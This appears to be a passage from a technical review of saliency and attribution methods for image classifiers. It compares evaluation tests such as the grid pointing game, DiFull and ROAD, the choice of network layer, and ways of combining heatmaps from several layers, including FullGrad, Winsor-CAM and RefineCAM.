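Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, avoid deleting pixels altogether. They use the grid pointing game, a localisation test from earlier work. A program joins four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid, choosing only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. The network processes the whole grid, and the heatmap for one class should fall on the photograph of that class. With $A^+(p)$ for the positive attribution at pixel $p$, the score for photograph $x_i$ is

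$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p\in x_j}A^+(p)}$$

If the four photographs receive 6, 1, 2 and 1 points and the first shows the class being explained, the score is 0.6. A uniform map scores 0.25.

The grid solves the background problem, because the dry grass around the gazelle is inside the gazelle's quarter. But the network can still use the other three quarters. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog, where features of one dog influence the score for the other, so a map that correctly marks both dogs loses points.

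Their second test, DiFull, removes this possibility. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the part of the network that turns the last grid into class scores. No head is connected to the other photographs, so any attribution outside the correct quarter must be an error. To make the test harder, Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners, so a method that only highlights everything typical of the class will mark both. A milder version, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but lets the receptive fields extend across the borders between photographs, as they would in an ordinary network.

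### Every method at the same layer

Published evaluations usually compare Grad-CAM at the last layer with gradient methods at the input. Rao and colleagues object that this gives Grad-CAM a much easier task, since it explains only the classification head, so they apply every method to the part of the network above the same layer. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended the comparison from two networks to seven: VGG11, VGG19, ResNet18, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. They computed 2,000 attributions per method in each setting.

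| Method | Grid pointing game, input | Grid pointing game, last layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | poor | good | near-perfect at all depths |
| Integrated gradients | poor | good | near-perfect at all depths |
| Grad-CAM | poor | good | also marks the disconnected copy |
| Positive-only relevance propagation | good | good | near-perfect at all depths |
| Occlusion (cover a patch, record the change) | weaker | good | good, slightly worse in late layers |
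| RISE (1,000 random masks) | poor | poor | poor |

For activation times gradient and integrated gradients, the score in the grid pointing game rose steadily from the input to the last layer. Grad-CAM scored poorly until close to the last layer, where all three methods did about equally well. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent lead over gradient methods therefore came from explaining less of the network.

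In five of the seven networks, this equality follows from algebra, because only global average pooling and a linear layer come after the last convolution. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline then give the same map as the other two methods, apart from a constant factor. Grad-CAM's final ReLU hardly matters, because negative values don't affect the score. The comparison is informative only for VGG11 and VGG19, where the gradient varies between positions, and the methods performed similarly there too. On VGG19, occlusion also agreed closely with them from grid to grid, which is useful support because occlusion uses no gradients.

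The algebraic equality no longer holds in DiFull, where the gradient of the top left photograph's score is zero in the other three quarters. Because Grad-CAM averages the gradient, it also marks the photograph of the same class in the bottom right corner. Activation times gradient leaves that corner blank, apart from slight leakage when the program enlarges the map. LayerCAM, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues left out of their blind-region test, does the same.

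Rao and colleagues also sorted each method's maps by score and averaged them within bands, with narrow bands for the best and worst 2%. Every method failed on some grids. In many of these failures, the last-layer maps marked features in another photograph that resembled the target class, so those maps might still correctly show what the network did.

### Blurring the map

Noisy input maps score badly in the grid pointing game partly because the score ignores negative attributions. Suppose the correct photograph has two neighbouring pixels with attributions of 5 and −1, and another photograph has two with 5 and −5. Only the two 5s count, so the score is 0.5. If we first add the attributions of neighbouring pixels within each photograph, the totals are 4 and 0, and the score is 1.

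Rao and colleagues did something close to this by blurring input-level maps with a Gaussian window $K$ pixels wide and a standard deviation of $K/4$. On VGG19, integrated gradients at the input scored higher with each increase in window size. With $K=257$ they scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though they explain the whole network. Blurring also did better than SmoothGrad, which averages maps over 15 noisy copies of the image and so needs many more passes. The exception was gradient times input on ResNet18, where blurring did not help.

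They then checked whether the blurred maps localise well on the same grids where Grad-CAM does. The table gives the rank correlation between each input-level method's localisation scores and those of Grad-CAM at the last layer.

| Input-level method | Network | No blur | $K=33$ | $K=65$ | $K=129$ | $K=257$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
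| Integrated gradients | ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The rise from 0.30 to 0.78 is impressive, but it concerns only scores. Two maps can each put 70% of their positive attribution on the right photograph while marking different parts of the animal. The examples in the paper do look alike, though the blurred maps are somewhat coarser. At $K=129$ the blur's standard deviation is about 32 pixels, twice the distance between neighbouring cells in VGG19's last convolutional layer, so it removes the fine detail that was the main advantage of an input-level map.

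Blurring did not improve gradient times input on ResNet152, and batch normalisation seems to be the cause. When Rao and colleagues tested this by adding batch normalisation to VGG19, blurring brought no systematic improvement there either. Batch normalisation can flip the sign of a contribution, so adding up neighbouring contributions no longer recovers the local evidence. Blurring improved integrated gradients in both kinds of network.

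The score rises with depth partly because each cell in a late layer combines many pixels, which cancels positive and negative noise as blurring does. In this experiment, the last layer's lead over integrated gradients on VGG19 disappeared once the input map was equally coarse. The information was present at the input, but spread over values too noisy for this score.

### High scores at every depth

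Relevance propagation was the only method that localised well from the input to the last layer with the settings that Rao and colleagues used first, which count only positive contributions in the convolutional layers. To test how much the result depends on this restriction, they tried a rule in which $\gamma$ sets the extra weight on positive contributions. The rule treats both signs alike at $\gamma=0$ and approaches the positive-only rule as $\gamma$ grows. Values up to 0.01 localised poorly, especially at the input. Larger values, including the commonly used 0.25, localised well at all depths.

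Rao and colleagues attribute this to the signs of the contributions. If the rule counts only positive contributions, a region with positive relevance at the last layer keeps it all the way to the pixels. The input map is then largely a last-layer map at a finer resolution. Its good score is therefore little evidence about the early layers, whose negative contributions the rule discards.

They also built a case in which the positive-only rule fails DiFull. They inserted a layer with two extra units, one that sums all the activations from the disconnected photographs and one that computes the negative of that sum. The two cancel in the next layer, so the network's outputs don't change. Suppose a unit in that next layer receives 3 from its own photograph, 100 from one extra unit and −100 from the other. Its value is still 3, but the positive-only rule sends 100/103 of its relevance, about 97%,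 to photographs that have no influence on it. With activation times gradient, the contributions from the two extra units cancel, so those photographs get no relevance. No one would train such a network, but it shows that a method can score well on one network and fail on another that computes the same outputs.

### From a score to a best layer

The grid pointing game does not measure faithfulness, so its results don't show that the last layer gives the most faithful map. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, the 2016 paper that introduced the original pointing game, describes it as a comparison of spatial selectiveness. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) points out that the original game and two related measures all assume that a good map overlaps a box drawn by a person. The grid version replaces the box with a whole photograph, which is better but still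 relies on an assumption about where the evidence should be.

DiFull measures one aspect of faithfulness, but it doesn't rank the layers, because activation times gradient passes at every depth. Rao and colleagues call DiFull a necessary but not sufficient condition. It doesn't check whether the attributions inside the correct quarter are right, so a map that marked only the sky above the gazelle would pass.

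DiPart is the clearest example of a map scoring lower because it shows a real influence. In DiPart, the scores of gradient methods fall as the explained layer moves from the last convolution towards the input. At the last layer, only cells at the correct photograph's position feed the classification head, so the map looks perfect. But those cells also respond to pixels just across the border, which the input-level map shows. In the grid pointing game, the receptive fields of deep networks also cross the borders, and a last-layer map hides this.

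Rao and colleagues describe the choice of layer as a trade-off between explaining more of the network and localising well. This seems right, although their blurring results suggest that noise and resolution account for some of the poor localisation.

A faithful map may also be of little use to people. Alqaraawi and colleagues showed 64 people examples of their network's decisions and asked them to predict whether it would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. People who also saw relevance maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). The maps helped people notice particular features, but a gain of under six points is small for a yes-or-no question. The study used only one kind of input-level map, so it doesn't show whether a map from a middle or late layer would help more.

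### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have kept these tests but mostly applied them to methods or networks rather than layers. *How to Probe* (2025) reports the grid pointing game and pixel deletion as separate measures. Wróbel and colleagues use both for vision transformers and remove the least important pixels first. They exclude grids in which a map has no positive attribution, whereas Rao and colleagues give such maps a score of zero. If a method produces no positive values on half the grids and scores 0.9 on the rest, its average is 0.9 under the first convention and 0.45 under the second. *Playing the network backward* also relies on localisation, and its score on the standard ViT-B/16 fell from 0.711 to 0.624 when it used the full gradient through the attention blocks, so the backward rule alone can change a score by almost 0.09.

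*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) tested the faithfulness of Grad-CAM maps on 90 trained states of three networks, always at the last convolutional layer. ResNet-50 and a small ConvNeXt gave more faithful maps than VGG-16, which the paper attributes to their more complex architectures. Another possible explanation is that Grad-CAM at that layer equals the exact map in ResNet-50 but not in the standard VGG-16. Repeating the test with activation times gradient would distinguish between these explanations.

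Domeniconi and colleagues did the most to check whether the tests themselves work. They placed coloured shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trained networks to name the shape. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so only the shape distinguishes them, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy. The correct map is therefore the shape or part of it, since a network might tell a square from a circle by one corner, and marking the whole square would then include too much.

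They compared several measures with this answer key. Average Drop agreed with it least. ROAD, a perturbation test that fills removed pixels with a blend of their surroundings, did much better. It removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels and averages the difference in confidence between removing the least important pixels and removing the most important. Like the borrowed-map test, ROAD uses only the ranking of the pixels, so raising every value of one map to the power of 1/8 left its score at 0.71, although the map looked entirely different. The same change lowered the score from their own measure, ARCC, from 0.83 to 0.63. ARCC combines ROAD with scores for how compact the map is and how little it changes when recomputed on the masked picture.

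An evaluation on 1,000 ImageNet pictures used ARCC, a metric for which higher values are better, to compare input-level methods with heatmaps from the end of each network's shallowest stage.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM++, shallowest stage | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
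| LayerCAM, shallowest stage | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

LayerCAM, which keeps the gradient at each position, beat Grad-CAM++ on all four networks, as expected at an early layer. It also beat gradient times input on three of the four. This suggests that moving even one stage into the network helps, but the evidence is weak because the methods differ in more than their layer and the scores vary a lot between pictures, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4. The scoring also rewards compact maps, which penalises the broad maps of late layers that masking tests favour.

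The shapes could be used to rank layers directly against a known answer, by applying one method to one network at every depth. Domeniconi and colleagues instead used them to rank measures, and took all their class activation maps from the shallowest stage.

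## Combining maps from several layers

Maps from early layers show fine detail, such as edges, but also mark irrelevant regions, while maps from late layers locate the object better but are blurred, so combining them seems natural. *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion* (2019) reported this pattern in ResNet-101 and combined maps from low and high layers. The combined maps looked more accurate, but this was judged only by eye. In measured tests, the benefit depends on which maps are combined and how.

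### The FullGrad map

The best-known combined map is the FullGrad map of Srinivas and Fleuret. The full-gradient decomposition provides a grid of input attributions and, for every channel of every convolutional layer, a grid of bias attributions. The program processes each grid in three steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every cell.
2. Rescale the grid so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 1.
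3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation.

It then adds all the grids. With $\psi$ for the three steps and $a^{b,l}_k$ for the bias attributions of channel $k$ in layer $l$, the map is

$$S=\psi(x\odot\nabla_x f_c)+\sum_l\sum_k\psi(a^{b,l}_k)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two grids cell by cell. The following example has one layer with two channels and four positions, before enlargement.

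| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A, bias attributions | 4 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Channel B, bias attributions | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Channel A, processed | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Channel B, processed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Map | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 |

The biases contribute 2.98 to the class score, but the map adds up to 3.25. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling, and rescaling multiplies each channel by a different factor. Enlarging the map spreads each value over many pixels, which inflates the total further. The map also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers. Srinivas and Fleuret call the map approximate, and note that summing over all positions without the processing would give the exact score.

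The processing also makes position 4 the brightest in the map, although its bias attributions add up to only 0.96, compared with 4 at position 1. Srinivas and Fleuret chose this form because it produced the sharpest maps, which they attribute to every channel counting independently at each position.

Rescaling each channel separately gives deep layers more weight, because they have more channels. The thirteen convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 4,224 channels in total. The six layers on the 28×28 and 14×14 grids have 3,072 of them, or 73%, while the two layers at full resolution have 3%. If each layer counted equally, these shares would be 46% and 15%. Grabska-Barwińska therefore argues that FullGrad gives too much weight to low-resolution maps. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, also say that deep layers dominate FullGrad, but they attribute this to larger activations. In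 the published formula, rescaling removes any effect of the activations' size, so the number of channels is the better explanation.

### Testing the FullGrad map

Srinivas and Fleuret first tested the map by removing pixels from ImageNet photographs, using a VGG-16 with batch normalisation. Removing the most important pixels first did not separate the methods well, because several changed the output about as much as random removal did. So they blackened the least important pixels first and measured the relative change in the top class's output. FullGrad caused the smallest change, ahead of Grad-CAM, plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

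Smooth maps have an advantage in this kind of test, and Srinivas and Fleuret did not compare FullGrad with maps taken from other images. But smoothness alone can't explain the result, since Grad-CAM's maps are even smoother. Grad-CAM had a separate disadvantage because its final ReLU sets whole regions to zero, so it doesn't rank the pixels within them, and the test removes those pixels first.

The second test removes the most important pixels from every picture in a data set and trains a new classifier on what remains. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that the new classifier could not find elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, using a nine-layer network related to VGG-16 and three runs, FullGrad lowered accuracy more than the other methods did. Retraining avoids showing a network pictures unlike its training data, but the new network may rely on parts of the picture that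 the original ignored, or on the shape of the removed regions. The test therefore measures which pixels hold useful information, and these may differ from the pixels the original network used.

Neither test measures whether the signs are correct. Srinivas and Fleuret added one that does, in which a program must turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing the pixels that support 8 and count against 3. The table compares this test with the removal of unimportant pixels from handwritten digits. Both versions of FullGrad in the table skip the rescaling step.

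| Method | Turning 8 into 3 (higher is better) | Change after removing 50% (lower is better) | Change after removing 90% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Plain gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad with absolute values | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad with signs | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

Keeping the signs moved FullGrad from fourth place to first in the digit-changing test but made it worse at finding unimportant pixels. Its lead in that test is small compared with how much scores varied between pictures, with a standard deviation of about 18. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, unlike on the digits, FullGrad did better with rescaling than without it. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the best processing depends on the metric and the data, and advise users to choose it by the metric that matters most for their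 application. A good score on that metric is then partly a result of this choice.

### Adding activity maps instead

Grabska-Barwińska replaces the bias maps with maps of hidden activity attributions. She adds up the channels of a layer with their signs, and only then takes absolute values, rescales and enlarges:

$$s=\Psi(a^{h,0})+\sum_{l\ge l_0}\Psi(a^{h,l})$$

Here $a^{h,l}$ is the activity map of layer $l$, $\Psi$ is the processing, and $l_0$ is the earliest hidden layer included. Each layer counts once, regardless of how many channels it has. In the four-position example, adding the channels first gives 4, −2, 0.02 and 0.96, so position 1 would remain the brightest.

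She measured the results with her borrowed-map test. In VGG-16, the sum of the top three layers already beat her version of FullGrad. All three have 14×14 grids, so the gain did not come from adding finer detail. Including more layers improved the map further, and the best map used every layer except the input, whose attributions made it worse.

In ResNet-50, summing the maps from the top two layers worked best. The sum did about as well as the penultimate layer alone in the comparison with borrowed maps, but it let more signal be removed in absolute terms. This second measure also rewards smoothness, so the case for two layers over one is weaker than the p-value below $10^{-70}$ suggests. Adding more layers lowered both measures slightly. Grabska-Barwińska suspects that downsampling patterns in the earlier maps caused the drop.

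She concludes that FullGrad works well because it combines layers, and that activity maps are better suited to being combined. The first claim is plausible, but her comparison does not show that her sum beats the published FullGrad. Her version of FullGrad adds the signed bias attributions within each layer before rescaling, whereas the published one rescales each channel separately. Srinivas and Fleuret also used a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, but hers has none and depends little on its biases. She reports no FullGrad result for ResNet-50, where biases matter more.

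In an ablation on transformers by Mehri and colleagues, FullGrad+ performed almost as well without its bias attributions, which supports her preference for activity maps. They also compared FullGrad+ with HiResCAM, which uses a single layer, after applying LibraGrad's corrections to both. When they deleted the most important patches first, FullGrad+ did better on all seven transformers, averaging 64.2 to HiResCAM's 50.6. Its advantage was less clear in agreement with object outlines, where it averaged 67.9 to HiResCAM's 65.1 but HiResCAM scored higher on three of the seven.

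### Counting evidence more than once

The bias attributions of different layers are separate terms of the class score, so adding them does not count anything twice. Adding activity maps does count contributions more than once, because the activations in one layer are computed from those in the layer below. In the small worked network, the activity totals are −3 at the input, 3 in the first hidden layer and 6 in the last. They add up to 6, although the score is 5. Adding the bias totals as well, as FullGrad+ does, gives 14.

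The identity for splitting the score shows what such a sum contains. Each activity total is the score minus the bias totals of all later layers. Adding them from the input up to layer $L-1$ gives

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}A^{h,l}=L\,f_c-\sum_{l=1}^{L}l\,A^{b,l}$$

The sum equals $L$ times the score, minus $l$ times the bias total of each layer $l$. In the worked network, this is $3\times5-(1\times6+2\times3-3\times1)=6$. Dividing by the number of layers gives 2, which also differs from the score of 5.

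In a zero-bias network, the average does equal the score, because every layer's activity total is the same. Averaging also produces better maps there. When Grabska-Barwińska averaged signed maps over the layers of the original ResNet-50, the quality of the combined map fell sharply as she included earlier layers, but it fell much less in the zero-bias version. This is probably because the original network's maps reverse sign between layers, so the same region counts for the class in one map and against it in another, and the two cancel.

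With absolute values and rescaling, even the zero-bias average no longer sums to the score. A sum of activity maps is therefore a heuristic for ranking regions and doesn't measure how many points each region contributed. The repeated counting may even help the ranking, since it moves regions that matter in many layers above noise that appears in only one.

### Weighting the layers

An equal sum treats a noisy early map like a good late one. Rebuffi and colleagues tried four ways to weight layers: by the spread of their features, by the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on them, by depth, and equally. They combined the weighted maps either as a sum or as a product, with the weights as exponents:

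$$M=\sum_j\gamma_j\,m_j\qquad\text{or}\qquad M=\prod_j m_j^{\gamma_j}$$

where $m_j$ is the map of layer $j$ and $\gamma_j$ is its weight. A product rewards agreement between layers. If two equally weighted maps have the values 0.9 and 0.1 at one position and 0.5 and 0.5 at another, the weighted sum is 0.5 at both, but the product is 0.3 at the first and 0.5 at the second.

The table gives pointing-game scores on PASCAL VOC, in percent, for the best single layer and the best of the eight combinations.

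| Method | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 90.2 → 91.2 | 81.9 → 83.8 | 86.4 → 86.9 | 74.5 → 77.4 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 → 88.7 | 77.0 → 79.1 | 86.0 → 86.8 | 72.6 → 74.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 → 90.5 | 82.3 → 82.6 | 86.6 → 80.6 | 74.0 → 67.8 |
| Plain gradient | 83.9 → 83.3 | 70.3 → 69.4 | 86.6 → 82.7 | 66.4 → 67.4 |

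Activation times gradient gained from combining maps in all four cases, most clearly on difficult images. Grad-CAM lost six points on VGG-16, as expected when most of the combined maps are poor. Combining does not help in general, since over all images only three of the nine methods tested gained on each network. Rebuffi and colleagues also chose the best layer and the best combination by their scores on the test images, so a gain of half a point could be due to chance.

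The choice of weights mattered more than the choice between sum and product. These are the gains for activation times gradient over its best single layer, on all images:

| Weights | ResNet-50, sum | ResNet-50, product | VGG-16, sum | VGG-16, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | +0.57 | +0.87 | +0.22 | +0.42 |
| Feature spread | +0.81 | +1.01 | −3.01 | −2.92 |
| Depth | +0.68 | +0.52 | +0.36 | +0.49 |
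| Equal | +0.58 | +0.32 | −0.61 | −0.25 |

Weighting by feature spread did best on ResNet-50 but worst on VGG-16, where the spread drops in the last two layers, so the best maps get too little weight. Weighting by depth is a sensible default because it needs no extra training and improved results on both networks.

These results seem to contradict Grabska-Barwińska's. She found that combining many layers helped VGG-16 and slightly hurt ResNet-50. Rebuffi and colleagues found the reverse with equal weights, so the weights can't explain the whole difference between the two studies.

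The choice of metric probably explains more of the disagreement. The pointing game considers only the brightest point in the map, so a late map can determine the region while an early map shifts the peak within it, and noise elsewhere does not affect the score. Grabska-Barwińska's test removes the least important pixels first, so its result depends on how well the map ranks the background, where noise from early layers does harm. She also added together as many as 18 maps for ResNet-50, most of them from early and middle layers, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues sampled fewer depths. Both effects on ResNet-50 are small, about one point in the pointing game and a weak decline in the perturbation test, so the safest conclusion is that combining layers changes little in that network.

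### Fusing and clipping Grad-CAM maps

Some methods try to improve the maps from shallow layers before adding them. LayerCAM does this with its position-by-position gradients, then merges the shallow maps with deeper ones. *VR-FuseNet* (2025), which classifies diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, uses LayerCAM because the method combines coarse location with fine detail. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) instead adds enlarged Grad-CAM maps from the five stages of VGG-16. It found that the shallow maps still held information about the class but that fusion introduced considerable noise, so it includes a truncation step.

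Winsor-CAM, by Wall and colleagues, keeps the Grad-CAM maps but limits how much any layer can dominate. It computes a map at every convolutional layer and enlarges them all to the largest grid. The importance of a layer is the average of its channels' Grad-CAM weights, or alternatively the largest of them, and layers with a negative importance are left out. The program then clips the importances at a percentile $p$ that the user chooses, converts them to weights between 0.1 and 1, and adds the weighted maps. For five layers, the weights might be:

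| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Weight without clipping | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Weight with clipping at 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

A low $p$ brings out edges and textures from early layers, while a high $p$ makes the deep layers dominate. The importance measure uses gradients without activations, so it depends on how a layer's activations are scaled. Doubling the activations and halving the weights that follow halves the layer's importance, even though every class score stays the same. Clipping reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

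Wall and colleagues tested six networks on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs that contain a single class. These are the results for DenseNet121, a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones:

| Measure | Grad-CAM, last layer | Winsor-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline (higher is better) | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| Distance between centres (lower is better) | 0.074 | 0.059 |
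| Confidence as important pixels are added (higher is better) | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| Confidence as important pixels are deleted (lower is better) | 0.242 | 0.197 |

These figures overstate Winsor-CAM's performance. Wall and colleagues computed eleven maps per photograph, one for each value of $p$, and reported the best result separately for each measure. They intend this to simulate an expert adjusting the setting, but an expert would not have the outline that they used to pick the best overlap. The best of eleven maps would also beat a single map if $p$ had only a random effect. A fairer comparison fixes $p$ for all photographs, and even the worst fixed setting beat FullGrad on every measure. That supports weighting layers instead of using FullGrad's sum, although the two methods also differ in the maps they add. The comparison with LayerCAM does not test LayerCAM's fusion of layers, because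 Wall and colleagues used only its last-layer maps.

RefineCAM, by Domeniconi and colleagues, multiplies maps instead of adding them, using maps from deep layers to suppress noise in a detailed map from a shallow layer. If the shallow map has the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at three positions and the deep map has 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.9, 0.72 and 0.07. The third value drops almost to zero, while the first two change little. Domeniconi and colleagues have in mind uses such as images of skin lesions, where a doctor needs to see whether the network relied on the border of a mole, which a 7×7 map is too coarse to show.

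The RefineCAM paper reports that its method consistently beats existing methods on ARCC, a measure the paper's authors created. However, ARCC rewards compact maps, and multiplying values between 0 and 1 can only lower them, so part of the advantage may come from the scoring. Multiplication also passes on the deep map's errors. If the deep map is near zero over pixels that the network used, the product will be near zero there too, even if the shallow map shows those pixels clearly.
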